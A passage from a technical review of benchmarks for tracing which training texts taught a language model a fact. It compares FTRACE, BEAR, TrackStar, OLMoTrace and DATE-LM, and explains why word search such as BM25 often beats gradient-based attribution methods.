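| Allow at most 100 facts per band that all three of their models get wrong | Facts that the models probably never learned |

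The first two rules leave 1.2 million facts in 97 relations. Several of the dropped relations allow answers at different levels of detail. Northfield, for example, is in both Rice County and Minnesota, so either could be the answer to a question about its administrative territory.

The rule about multiple answers depends on how many answers the dataset lists. It removes the question about France's borders because the dataset lists several bordering countries. The question about Gervais probably remained because the dataset listed only one profession for him.

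The six frequency bands each cover a tenfold range, from 1–10 co-occurrences in C4 up to 100,000–1,000,000. The five lower bands supply 1,000 facts each and the top band only 415, for a total of 5,415. Because the bands start at 1, the sample excludes facts whose two entities never appear in the same passage.

The cap of 25 limits how often an answer can appear, but an answer can still be common. If a band contains 100 facts about countries, 25 of them can have the answer "USA". That share is much lower than in a relation where 72% of the answers are the same, but slightly higher than the LAMA average of 22%.

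The last rule makes the sample much easier than the full set of 1.2 million facts. At most 600 of the 5,415 sampled facts can be ones that all three models get wrong, so at least 89% are answered correctly by one or more models, possibly by guessing. The largest model answers about 71% of the sample correctly, compared with 32.4% of the full set.

The average score depends on the benchmark's deliberately balanced mix of rare and common facts. Suppose a method has an MRR of 0.20 on facts with up to 100 co-occurrences and 0.40 on the rest. The rarer group makes up 2,000 of the 5,415 queries, so the overall MRR is about 0.33. In a collection where 80% of the facts are that rare, the same method would score 0.24. Results for each frequency band are more informative because a single average doesn't show which kinds of fact a method handles well.

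### BEAR and other probes

The factual-knowledge test *BEAR* controls for several of these problems. It has 7,731 questions covering 60 relations, each one-to-one or many-to-one. For each question, a program inserts every possible answer into a template, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the highest probability. For example, the sentences for Uganda include "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and versions that name Thimphu, Buenos Aires and other capitals instead.

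The selection rules differ from those of the TrackStar study in a few ways:

- **Balanced answers.** Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, so always choosing the same one doesn't help. Random guessing scores 4.7%.
- **Revealing names.** A program removes subjects whose names resemble the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for "Apple". Unlike the filter in *E-BERT*, it only compares spelling, so it would not remove a question because "Jean" sounds French.
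- **Well-known entities.** Each entity's Wikipedia page must have had at least 10,000 views between 2016 and 2023.
- **Unsuitable relations.** BEAR leaves out "residence" because people move, and "made from material" because Wikidata often lists only some of the materials. It also omits "country", the relation in the Carleton example, because its subjects range from ships to websites and no single template suits them all.

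Balancing the answers in a benchmark can leave the number of questions per relation uneven. WIKI-UNI has evenly distributed answers, but *BEAR* reports that seven of WIKI-UNI's 41 relations supply more than half of its questions. BEAR therefore also aims for about 150 questions in each many-to-one relation.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) still uses BEAR to test whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, but BEAR does not identify the training texts that a fact-tracing method should find. Its multiple-choice format also changes what is being traced, because a model may rank Kampala above the other options without being able to produce it when no options are given.

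Even well-known entities can be too rare in a small training corpus. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions, reports that only 601 of BEAR's 7,731 facts have entities that co-occur more than ten times in a corpus of 5.6 billion tokens. The evaluation leaves out facts with fewer than ten co-occurrences, on the grounds that a model would have had little chance to learn them. It finds the source texts for the rest by collecting every sentence that names both entities, which is another use of distant supervision.

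## How much does the score depend on how many texts are searched?

An attribution method is more likely to rank a supporting text first when it has fewer other texts to rank. In FTRACE, each method ranks a few hundred texts per query. Chang and colleagues had their methods rank 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and then 365 million web passages. In their tests, TRAK's MRR was 0.401 with a small pool and 0.001 with all the Wikipedia sentences.

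### FTRACE's candidate pool

For each query, Akyürek and colleagues build a candidate pool from four sets of texts:

- all the labelled supports for the query
- the 100 texts that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random texts with the same answer as the query
- 100 random texts of any kind

The pool therefore contains at most 300 distractors, and usually fewer, because BM25's top 100 tends to include some labelled supports.

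TracIn took about 15 minutes to score the pool for one query. At that rate, scoring all 1.56 million training examples would take roughly six weeks per query. Compressing the gradients would have made this faster, but then a low score could have come from the compression instead of the method.

A small pool makes scores too high, but the direction of the error is known. Let D be the full set of training texts and C the candidate pool, and suppose both contain every labelled support for a query. The rank of the first labelled support is:

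rank = 1 + (number of distractors that score higher than the best labelled support)

Every distractor in C is also in D, so searching D can only add distractors above the support. This gives rank_C ≤ rank_D for each query, and therefore:

MRR_C ≥ MRR_D

The MRR over the pool is an upper bound on the MRR over the full set. This is guaranteed only if the pool contains all the labelled supports, since leaving out the highest-ranked one could make the rank worse, and if a text's score doesn't depend on which other texts are in the pool.

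For BM25, the pool gives the exact score when the first labelled support ranks in the top 100 among all the texts. If that support ranks 40th, for example, the 39 distractors above it are also in the pool, so it still ranks 40th. If the first labelled support ranks below 100th, it may rank higher in the pool than among all the texts, but its reciprocal rank is below 0.01 either way. The possible error is somewhat larger if the 100 texts include several maskings of the same sentence.

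### Which comparisons the pool allows

If a method scores below BM25 in the pool, it would also score below BM25 over the full set:

MRR_D(method) ≤ MRR_C(method) < MRR_C(BM25) = MRR_D(BM25)

TracIn's 48.56% against BM25's 77.55% on real facts is a result of this kind, so a full search could not have reversed it.

A method that beats BM25 in the candidate pool may not beat it in a full search. On FTRACE's invented facts, TracIn reached an MRR of 100% and BM25 reached 87.69%. TracIn's figure is only an upper bound on its score in a search of all 3.19 million training examples, so it might lose its lead there.

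Scores on this pool also don't show whether embeddings or TracIn is better. On real facts, embeddings scored 64.29% and TracIn 48.56% with the fine-tuned model, but both figures are upper bounds. The pool includes the texts that BM25 most easily mistakes for supports, but not those that the embedding method most easily mistakes for them. If the embedding method's worst mistakes are outside the pool, a full search would lower its score more than TracIn's.

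### How small error rates add up

Suppose the best labelled support for a query scores higher than all but one in 10,000 distractors. The expected number of distractors ahead of it is the size of the search divided by 10,000:

| Distractors searched | Expected number ahead of the support | Approximate reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.985 |
| 19.6 million | 1,960 | 0.0005 |
| 365 million | 36,500 | 0.00003 |

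The method ranks the supporting text first about 97% of the time when there are 300 distractors, but ranks it far below the top ten when there are 365 million.

This calculation treats the distractors as random texts and keeps the number of supports fixed. Up to 200 of FTRACE's 300 distractors resemble the query in some way, so its pool is harder than 300 random texts.

### Why TRAK's score collapsed

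TRAK's score fell sharply when it had to search more texts. Its MRR was 0.401 when Chang and colleagues repeated the FTRACE test of Park and colleagues with a small pool, similar to the original result. Over all 19.6 million T-REx sentences, its MRR and Recall@10 were both 0.001, so it found a labelled support in its top ten for about five of the 5,415 queries.

Chang and colleagues trace most of the collapse to two features of TRAK. One is the way it corrects for the model's confidence. TRAK uses the gradient of the log-odds loss and converts it to the ordinary loss by multiplying by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the right token. A sentence has many tokens, each with its own probability p_t and log-odds gradient g_t, so the exact conversion is:

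∇L = Σ (1 − p_t) g_t

TRAK instead applies a single correction to the whole text, based on the average probability p̄:

(1 − p̄) Σ g_t

If a text has two tokens, and the model gives one a probability of 0.98 and the other 0.10, the exact weights are 0.02 and 0.90. TRAK gives both tokens a weight of 0.46, so a token the model could already predict counts as much as one it hadn't yet learned. When Chang and colleagues changed the correction from one per token to one per text, the MRR fell from 0.122 to 0.001.

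TRAK also doesn't divide by the lengths of the gradients. In a simpler method without the log-odds step, adding this division raised the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266.

Pool size may not explain the whole drop. In FTRACE, mT5 predicts only the hidden words, often a single short name, so one correction for the whole text does little harm. Chang and colleagues trained models that predict every token in a sentence. They don't specify which model they used for the small pool, so some of the difference could come from the model.

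Log-odds gradients can still be useful with the right correction. With a correction for each token and gradients of equal length, Chang and colleagues got an MRR of 0.293 using log-odds, compared with 0.295 using the ordinary loss. Yu and colleagues also use log-odds gradients, but they score each token separately and combine the highest scores.

### How TrackStar scores a text

TrackStar combines several corrections that earlier methods had used separately. Its score for a training text z and a query q is:

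score(z, q) = [G(z) / ‖G(z)‖] · [G(q) / ‖G(q)‖]

where G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

The terms, in the order in which TrackStar applies them, are:

- **∇L(z)** is the gradient of the loss. For a training text it covers every token, and for a query it covers only the answer, such as "USA". TrackStar uses all the model's parameters except those that represent individual tokens. On FTRACE, by contrast, TracIn did best with the token parameters alone.
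- **V** holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, which the training algorithm had already estimated. Dividing by √V prevents a few parameters with unusually large gradients from dominating the score.
- **P** is a random projection that compresses billions of numbers into 65,536 while roughly preserving dot products. Chang and colleagues arrange the gradients in 16 large matrices and multiply each by random matrices on both sides, which leaves 16 grids of 64 × 64 numbers.
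- **R** approximates the Hessian. It records which directions are common and large among the compressed gradients, and multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks those directions. Because this happens to both gradients, the dot product contains R⁻¹, like the inverse Hessian in an influence function.
- **‖G(z)‖** is the length of the result. Dividing by it turns the score into a cosine.

The new element is the way Chang and colleagues calculate R:

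R = λR_eval + (1 − λ)R_train

R_train comes from the training texts and R_eval from the test queries. Every query for the relation "country" contains the words "is located in the following country:", so the gradients of these queries share a large component. With R_train alone, the top results often resembled the template instead of the fact. Adding R_eval reduces the weight of the shared component.

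Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.90 for T-REx and 0.99 for C4, so that the roughly 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 directions in the queries count for less. C4 needs a higher value because its longer passages have larger gradients, which would otherwise dominate R.

This helps most when a researcher has many similar queries, as in a benchmark. Someone who wants to trace a single answer would have to write similar queries or use R_train alone.

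### Results on the T-REx sentences

Chang and colleagues tested versions of the method with different corrections on their largest model. Gecko is a separate embedding network built for search.

| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of compressed gradients | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| With equal lengths | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| With equal lengths and R_train | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| With equal lengths and V | 0.300 | 0.413 |
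| With equal lengths, R_train and V | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| TrackStar (equal lengths, V and mixed R) | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 |

Dividing by length makes the largest difference. V and R_train each help a little, but using both is no better than using V alone, probably because they both correct for directions in which gradients vary a lot. Mixing in the queries adds another 0.07.

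Dividing by length can also favour very short texts, in which one name makes up most of the gradient. In *Under the Influence*, 22% of the top results for one method on Wikipedia had no finite verb, and most of these named one of the right entities. One was "Buenos Aires, October 23."

TrackStar scored clearly higher than the other gradient-based versions but well below BM25 and Gecko. It did better than both on a separate measure of how much a text changes the model's answer.

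The wording of the queries also affects the results. Chang and colleagues tried two other templates for each relation, such as "The birthplace of … is" instead of "… was born in the city of:". TrackStar's MRR fell to 0.331 with one set and 0.299 with the other, and it came last with all three sets of templates. BM25 scored higher than Gecko with both new sets, so Gecko's small lead in the table depends on the template.

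TrackStar's MRR rose with model size, over the course of training, and with the number of values in each compressed gradient. For the two smaller models, the improvement from adding values had begun to level off at 65,536, but for the largest model it had not, so less compression would probably raise the largest model's score further.

### Why did BM25 do better on a larger corpus?

Chang and colleagues then used the same 5,415 queries to search all 365 million passages of C4:

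| Method | MRR, T-REx | MRR, C4 | Recall@10, T-REx | Recall@10, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.687 | 0.773 | 0.845 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.636 | 0.794 | 0.826 |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.496 | 0.515 |

C4 has about 19 times as many texts, but BM25's MRR rose by almost 0.10. This doesn't contradict the upper-bound argument, because C4 is a different collection with different labels, and the argument is about a pool and a larger set with the same labelled supports.

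One likely reason is that C4 contains more supporting texts. The T-REx sentences include an average of only 2.5 labelled supports per fact. For many of the facts, C4 has more than 1,000 passages that name both entities, and some of these state the fact. If the numbers of supports and distractors both grow 19-fold, the mix at the top of a ranking can stay the same.

The labeling also changed. An entailment model labeled the C4 passages, so a method could get credit for retrieving support that an aligner would have missed.

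Finally, the texts are longer. A C4 passage can have up to 2,048 tokens, so it has more room for both names and a statement of the fact. This helps a method that looks for names, but it can hurt one that adds up the gradient of a whole passage, because a single relevant sentence may contribute little to the total.

Without the division by length, a dot product scored an MRR of only 0.003 on C4, even with the correction V, often because it ranked long, irrelevant passages highly. TrackStar still sometimes favoured repetitive text. When Chang and colleagues used it to trace the model's answer that "Présent" is in English, one of the top results was a page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over.

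These tests can't show how much each change contributed. Researchers would need to rank the same labelled supporting texts against increasingly large samples of one corpus to isolate the effect of size.

### The cost of storing gradients

TrackStar calculates the compressed gradient of each training text once and stores it in an index for later queries. The index for C4 takes up 87 TB. Each compressed gradient has 65,536 numbers, which take up about 262 kilobytes at four bytes per number, while the average passage is about 440 tokens long. The index is therefore more than 100 times the size of the text.

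A newer method called LoRIF stores less for each text. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which uses LoRIF to trace unsafe behaviour to training data, explains that the method replaces a grid of 1,024 numbers per layer with 64 numbers. These form a column of 32 and a row of 32, which are multiplied to approximate the original 32 × 32 grid. The same step would shrink TrackStar's index to less than 3 TB but lose some information. LoRIF has made gradient-based attribution possible for a model with 70 billion parameters.

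Another option is not to store the gradients at all. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that includes the first open-source version of TrackStar. The library can process the training texts once and keep only their scores for a fixed list of queries. This needs little storage and no compression, but each new query requires another pass through the data.

Quirke and colleagues also tested how well several methods predict the effect of changing the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, 400 times on different selections of text. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.184 for TrackStar and 0.257 for EK-FAC, which did not compress its gradients. They consider TrackStar's lower correlation consistent with its use of compression, though the two methods differ in other ways.

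### Searching the training data of open models

Chang and colleagues could search all of their model's training data because they trained the model themselves. Other researchers can do this only when a developer publishes the training data. EleutherAI published the Pile, the collection it used to train its Pythia models, and the Allen Institute for AI published the data for its OLMo models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a newer OLMo family, lists Apertus and Stanford's Marin among the other fully open models.

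Open data shows which texts a model was trained on, but not which of them state a given fact or taught it to the model. Search tools differ in how much of this missing information they provide.

OLMoTrace searches the largest collection, the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo 2. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the tool works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the model's response that occur word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence.
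2. Keep the stretches with the rarest combinations of words, up to one for every 20 tokens in the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge stretches that overlap and excerpts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's response as the query.

The search is fast because Liu and colleagues sort every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Halving the search range about 42 times is enough to find the right place among 4.6 trillion positions. A typical response takes 4.5 seconds.

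OLMoTrace has no list of which documents state each fact. Liu and colleagues measured how relevant the retrieved documents were to the model's response, on a scale from 0 to 3, and GPT-4o gave the top document an average score of 1.82. A document can be relevant without stating the fact, and exact matching misses documents that state it in other words.

Computer code offers a clearer test of exact matching because researchers can take a snippet from a known file and change its variable names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace this way. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its MRR was 30 to 45 points lower. Each changed name breaks up the match, and many other files contain the short pieces that remain.

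*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks whether OLMo 2 was exposed to an entity by counting exact matches for the entity's name in the model's training data. Its questions cover common entities, entities that appear only once, and, for comparison, events after OLMo 2's release in March 2025. This method doesn't identify the text from which the model learned a fact.

The comparison is also biased because Ye and colleagues removed any question about later events that at least one of their three models answered correctly in open-ended form. They did this to exclude facts the models might already have known, but it also lowers the models' expected accuracy on the remaining questions.

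Researchers also need to check that an index was built from the model's training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) searches a public index of Dolma 1.7 to explain the behaviour of OLMo 2 models. Liu and colleagues list a different collection, olmo-mix-1124, as OLMo 2's pretraining data. The two collections overlap, but a document from the index may not have been in OLMo 2's training data.

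### LMEnt: a corpus with labelled entities

*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) labels the entities before training the models. Its corpus is English Wikipedia, with 3.6 billion tokens divided into 10.5 million chunks. It finds entities using the links that Wikipedia's editors added, an entity linker, and a program that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. This produces 400 million mentions, each with one or more possible Wikidata identifiers.

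The labels distinguish entities with the same name. "Buffalo" can mean the city or its football team, the Buffalo Bills, and an article about one of the team's players uses it for both. A search by identifier finds the chunks that mention the team, including those that call it "the Bills", but not those that mention only the city.

Gottesman and colleagues compared searching by identifier with searching by name, using a language model to judge the results for 1,000 entities. Searching by identifier found more correct chunks for 66% to 80% of the entities, depending on which name search it was compared with. At least 97% of its results were correct, even in long lists, compared with 84% for a search using only the main name with exact capitals. Accepting every alias and ignoring capitals found more texts, but only 27% of the results were correct.

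They also trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on this corpus and recorded when each chunk appeared in each model's training. For any fact, a researcher can list the chunks that mention both entities and the training steps at which they appeared. This record is more complete than T-REx's, but it has the weakness of distant supervision because a chunk can mention both entities without stating the fact.

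The labelling took five days on eight powerful graphics processors. At that speed, labelling OLMo 2's training data would take about 17 years on the same processors.

### Testing sources by retraining

Retraining can provide evidence of cause, but usually only for a small part of the data or a small model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeat one stretch of pretraining from a saved version of a model. In the next batch, they edit the documents that match a fact, then train on the edited batch. Comparing the result with the original model shows whether those documents mattered at that point in training.

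A batch can contain several million documents, which is small enough for a wide range of search methods. Nadkarni and colleagues note that only the simplest methods, such as searching for names, are practical for billions of documents. They also found that the documents they matched don't fully explain what the model learned, so those documents would make an incomplete answer key.

*Under the Influence* trains small models from scratch on a full set of texts and on a filtered copy without the sentences that name both entities in a fact. The filter also removes sentences that name only one of them, unless that entity has at least 30,000 mentions. The test covers facts that the full model answers correctly and the filtered model doesn't. This left 52 facts for a model trained on mixed public texts and 261 for one trained on Wikipedia. In both cases, the filtered model still answered correctly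 for more than half of the facts that the full model had learned.

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) found a similar problem when it removed only the Persian training sentences that name both entities. The model still answered many of the questions in Persian. It could have learned the facts from English or from the remaining Persian sentences, so the study used a broader removal based on the subject for its main tests.

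Searching the full corpus was impractical for *Under the Influence*, so the pool for each fact contains a fixed sample of 5 million sentences plus all the sentences removed for that fact. For the best method, at most 35% of the top ten results named both entities with the mixed texts, and 26% with Wikipedia. As in FTRACE, the pool has all the target sentences but only some of the distractors, so searching the full corpus would probably give lower figures.

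## Why does word search so often beat methods that use the model?

BM25 scored higher than gradient-based methods on real facts in tests by Akyürek and colleagues, Park and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues, even though it doesn't use the model to rank sentences. This is in large part because T-REx labels sentences by the names they contain, and BM25 ranks them by nearly the same names.

### Scoring a query by hand

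Akyürek and colleagues used a version of the formula called BM25+. For a training text z and a query q, the score is:

score(z, q) = Σ log((N+1)/N_t) × [(k₁+1)·f / (k₁·(1 − b + b·L/L_avg) + f) + 1]

The sum runs over the words t in the query, including the answer. As before, N_t of the N texts contain t, and the logarithm is the word's weight. The text contains the word f times and is L words long, and the average text is L_avg words long. The setting k₁ limits how much repeating a word helps, and b controls the penalty for long texts. As printed, the formula adds the final 1 for every query word, whether or not the text contains it. This raises every text's score equally, so we can ignore it.

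Take the query "Mishal Husain works for BBC" and suppose there are a million texts. In this made-up example, 10 texts contain "Mishal", 100 contain "Husain", 5,000 contain "BBC", 20,000 contain "works" and 300,000 contain "for". The weights of these words are 11.5, 9.2, 5.3, 3.9 and 1.2. With the common settings k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a text of average length adds exactly its weight. A word that occurs three times adds 1.67 times its weight. Here are the scores for four of the texts from the FTRACE example, treating them all as average in length:

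| Text | Matching words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The *Star Spell* sentence (labelled support) | Mishal, Husain, BBC | 26.0 |
| A sentence about someone else who "works for the BBC" | works, for, BBC (three times) | 13.9 |
| A sentence about the physicist Tasneem Zehra Husain | Husain | 9.2 |
| A sentence about a BBC sitcom | for, BBC | 6.5 |

The labelled sentence ranks first by a wide margin, although it contains neither "works" nor "for". It would still rank first if it were twice the average length (17.9) or if it didn't contain "BBC" (20.7). Matching a rare name is usually enough to put the labelled sentence first.

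### Why the labels suit BM25

AllEnt, the T-REx aligner that probably supplied most of FTRACE's labels, aligns a sentence with a triple if the entity linker recognises both entities in it. BM25 also tends to rank sentences that contain both names highest. If the linker misses a nickname or an old name, the sentence gets no label, so ranking it low doesn't hurt BM25's score.

Wrong labels can also raise BM25's score. If AllEnt labels the sentence about a band touring France and Spain as support for the fact that the two countries share a border, BM25 scores better for ranking it highly, while a method that correctly ranks it low scores worse.

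Chen and colleagues measured how much BM25 depends on wording by running 100 FTRACE queries through an automatic paraphraser. The share of queries for which BM25's top result was a labelled support fell from 83% to 62%, and recall in the top 25 results fell from 0.52 to 0.42. In the worked example, rewording "works for" would not change the labelled sentence's score, so the paraphraser probably also altered some of the names. Punctuation may also have contributed, because this version of BM25 splits text at spaces and treats "BBC." and "BBC" as different words.

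Even with paraphrased queries, BM25 did far better than TracIn, whose top result was a labelled supporting example for only 19% of the original queries. Part of TracIn's difficulty comes from the fill-in-the-blank format. The gradient depends on which words the model has to predict, so hiding "BBC" and hiding "Mishal Husain" in the same sentence can produce very different gradients. Chen and colleagues found that TracIn missed supporting examples that hid a different part of the fact than the query did. It often chose examples that shared only the hidden word with the query. For a query about the Comptroller of Maryland, its second result was a list of states where a species lives, with "Maryland" hidden.

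BM25 doesn't distinguish a text that supports a claim from one that contradicts it. Chen and colleagues give an example from VitaminC, which contains both kinds of text. For the claim that a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25 ranked a text giving the figure as 221 million first and one giving it as 95 million second. This weakness has little effect on BM25's results on FTRACE, because Wikipedia introductions seldom contradict each other about someone's employer or birthplace.

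### Why did the embedding layer work best?

Some of the model-based methods in FTRACE also seem to rely on shared words. Akyürek and colleagues tried TracIn and embeddings with different layers of mT5, and both did best with the embedding layer alone. This layer stores a list of numbers for each token and comes first in the model, before any layer has combined information from different words.

The embedding method's result is easy to interpret, because averaging the embedding layer's output captures which words a text contains but almost nothing about how they relate. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity, meaning similarity in wording.

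TracIn is more complicated. Yeh, Taly and colleagues had already found that the embedding layer worked best for TracIn on other tasks, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022). They show that the score becomes a sum over shared words:

score(z, q) = Σ g_w(z) · g_w(q), over words w that occur in both z and q

Here g_w(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the table entry for w. If a text doesn't contain a word, the gradient for that word's entry is zero, so two texts with no words in common get a score of zero. BM25 also scores texts by the words they share, but it weights those words using word counts, while TracIn's weights come from gradients that pass back through all the later layers and therefore depend on how the model used the word in context.

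Yeh and colleagues also explain why later layers can work badly. In a small model that sorts news articles by topic, they found that the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two articles was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last. The last layer processes all articles in a similar way, so its gradients make unrelated articles look alike.

FTRACE may push methods towards word matching. Its labels favour shared names, so choosing the layer with the highest score may simply select the one most sensitive to those names. But Yeh and colleagues used no such labels when they compared layers. They removed the top-ranked training texts, retrained the news model and measured its confidence in the correct topic. Confidence fell by an average of 0.077 when they chose the texts with the first layer, 0.075 with the second and 0.016 with the last. In that task at least, early layers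 that are sensitive to wording were better at finding texts that affected the model.

Yeh and colleagues argue that a method based on shared words can still find texts that say the same thing differently, because most models add the same start and end markers to every text. These markers count as shared words, and their gradients carry information about the whole text. In their tests, the method still beat last-layer methods when the training texts had almost no ordinary words in common with the test text. FTRACE's examples also share markers, including the one for the gap, so TracIn's score there doesn't come from word matching alone.

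### How DATE-LM swaps the answers

*DATE-LM* contains a test that its creators designed to stop methods from succeeding through word overlap. It uses facts from ROME, a 2022 project on editing the facts stored in language models. Each fact is a short prompt and its answer, such as "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" and "Italy". The dataset is built as follows:

1. Choose 20 answer entities at random and collect all the facts that have them as answers.
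2. Set aside 10% of these facts for testing and use the rest for training.
3. In half of each entity's training facts, replace the answer with a particular wrong one. In the published example, "Canada" replaces "Italy", so the model learns that Caciocavallo, an Italian cheese, comes from Canada. Other pairs include Google and Microsoft, and guitar and piano.
4. Add 3,000 unrelated facts, for a total of 5,473 training texts.
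5. Fine-tune a model on these texts and ask it the test questions five times. Keep only the questions to which it gives the swapped answer every time.

One question that passed is where Pietro Ferrero died. The correct answer is Italy, but the model outputs Canada. An attribution method then has to find the training texts with the Italy–Canada swap, such as the one about the cheese.

No training text states that Ferrero died in Canada. The model learned to write "Canada" where "Italy" is correct and applied that swap to a new person. The labelled supports therefore contain the same swap as the query, but not the queried fact.

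The test reduces word overlap by asking about subjects that the training texts don't cover, so BM25 loses its best clue, the rare name. Swapping the answer alone would not hide a text from BM25, because the model's wrong answer also appears in the swapped texts. If the query includes that answer, as in FTRACE, BM25 can still search for the word "Canada".

### Results with and without the swap

*DATE-LM* also tests the same methods on part of FTRACE, using 285 facts with ten supports each and 5,000 unrelated texts. The table compares the two settings for Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters. Rep-Sim compares the model's activations at the last token of each text. Grad Dot uses the dot product of the gradients, and Grad Sim uses their cosine. LESS also uses a cosine, but first rescales the gradients to match the training algorithm and then compresses them.

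| Method | Recall@50, FTRACE | Recall@50, swapped | MRR, FTRACE | MRR, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.780 | 0.305 | 0.680 | 0.771 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.120 | 0.376 | 0.231 | 0.790 |
| Grad Dot | 0.113 | 0.466 | 0.111 | 0.768 |
| Grad Sim | 0.226 | 0.493 | 0.350 | 0.836 |
| LESS | 0.174 | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.772 |

In the swapped setting, BM25 falls from first to last on Recall@50, while the gradient-based methods find about half of the supports. BM25's MRR, however, is higher than on FTRACE and only 0.065 below Grad Sim's.

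Besides word overlap, the two settings differ in how many supports there are to find. About 2,470 of the 5,473 training texts are about the 20 chosen entities, and half of those contain a swap, which makes about 62 supports per entity on average. Having more supports makes it easier to rank one near the top, so MRR tends to rise for every method. High recall becomes harder to reach because only 50 texts fit in the top 50. For an entity with 62 supports, even a perfect method would have a recall of about 0.81, compared with 1.00 on FTRACE.

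Removing word overlap could explain why BM25's recall fell, but not why Grad Sim's more than doubled. One possible explanation is saturation, where a pretrained model may already know many of FTRACE's facts, leaving little gradient signal. It would not have learned beforehand that Caciocavallo comes from Canada. The swapped setting therefore changes both the wording and how new the information is, and we can't tell how much each affects recall.

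The Pythia result is also based on very few questions. The test set has about 275, and Pythia gave the swapped answer to 9.1% of them, so at most about 25 could pass the filter. If the first support moved from second place to first for three of those questions, the MRR would rise by 0.06, nearly the whole gap between BM25 and Grad Sim.

Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because it gave the swapped answer to 43.6% of the questions, or about 120. Grad Sim scored 0.970 on MRR and 0.626 on recall, well above BM25's 0.826 and 0.313. However, Rep-Sim did just as well as Grad Sim without using gradients, and Grad Dot did worse than BM25, with an MRR of 0.303. Using the model can help a lot here, depending on how a method uses it.

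### The retraining check

To test whether the top-ranked texts caused the swapped answers, *DATE-LM* removes each method's top ten texts per entity and retrains the model. The table shows, for each method, how often the retrained model still gives the swapped answer. The original model always gave it, because the filter kept only questions where it did.

| Model | Grad Sim | LESS | Rep-Sim | BM25 | Grad Dot |
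|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 12.7% | 12.4% | 13.3% | 17.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.2% | 14.8% | 28.3% | 22.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 23.0% | 20.2% | 27.3% | 32.5% |

Removing Grad Sim's choices had a larger effect than removing BM25's for all three models. The difference was large for Llama-3.1-8B, which almost never gave the swapped answer without Grad Sim's choices but still gave it about a quarter of the time without BM25's.

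Removing ten of about 62 supports eliminated at least two-thirds of the swapped answers, whichever method chose the texts. This overall drop is harder to interpret because *DATE-LM* reports no control in which a model is retrained on all the texts or after removing random ones. Some answers may have changed only because retraining is never exactly repeatable. This affects all the methods, so the methods' ranking is more informative than the size of the drop.

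The same check on FTRACE measures how often the model still gives the right answer. Pythia-1B was right 49.3% of the time with BM25's top ten texts removed and 36.7% with those of LESS removed. LESS had found far fewer of the labelled supports than BM25, yet removing its choices affected the model's answers more. This was also true for the two Llama models, though the gap was smaller for Llama-3.2-1B (35.7% for BM25 and 30.4% for LESS).

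### Is word overlap a shortcut or a real clue?

*DATE-LM* describes word overlap as a shortcut that lets simple methods do well without finding what influenced the model. The FTRACE retraining results and BM25's lower scores on paraphrased queries support this view. BM25 also scored below TracIn and embeddings on FTRACE-Synth, which gives each invented entity four written forms, though the TracIn and embedding scores are only upper bounds.

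Gradient-based methods do not seem to be just a less accurate form of word search, because their rankings do not closely resemble BM25's. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five datasets, including fact-tracing data from *DATE-LM*. For random pairs of training texts, they tested whether one method's scores could predict which text another method would rank higher. Predictions between two methods of the same type were often more than 75% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Between different types, only word search and separate embedding networks predicted each other with more than 65% accuracy.

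Gradients therefore measure something different from word overlap, but it may not be real influence, since two rankings also disagree when one is mostly noise. Schoenegger and Roth also used 1,000 random texts for each dataset and model, so we can learn little from their results about how methods order the few texts that name a query's subject.

There is also a good case that word overlap is natural in texts that teach facts. A text that teaches a model where Mishal Husain works will normally name both her and the BBC. Kandpal and colleagues found that models did much worse on common facts when trained without the documents that named both entities. On this view, a test whose supports never mention the subject is artificial and penalises BM25 for using a usually reliable clue.

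The CATT benchmark supports this argument because its answer key doesn't come from matching names. Yu and colleagues had a language model generate the documents for each invented fact, so they know which documents state it. BM25 still found nearly all of them, even among texts that imitated the query's format. But each invented function has a unique name, which makes word search unusually easy, and Yu and colleagues call for datasets in which word overlap is less useful.

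These findings are compatible. Shared names are a good guide to which texts state a fact, which is mostly what FTRACE measures, but a weaker guide to which of those texts changed a particular model. The swapped setting in *DATE-LM* tests influence better, but it traces a habit the model learned from many texts instead of a fact that one text can state.

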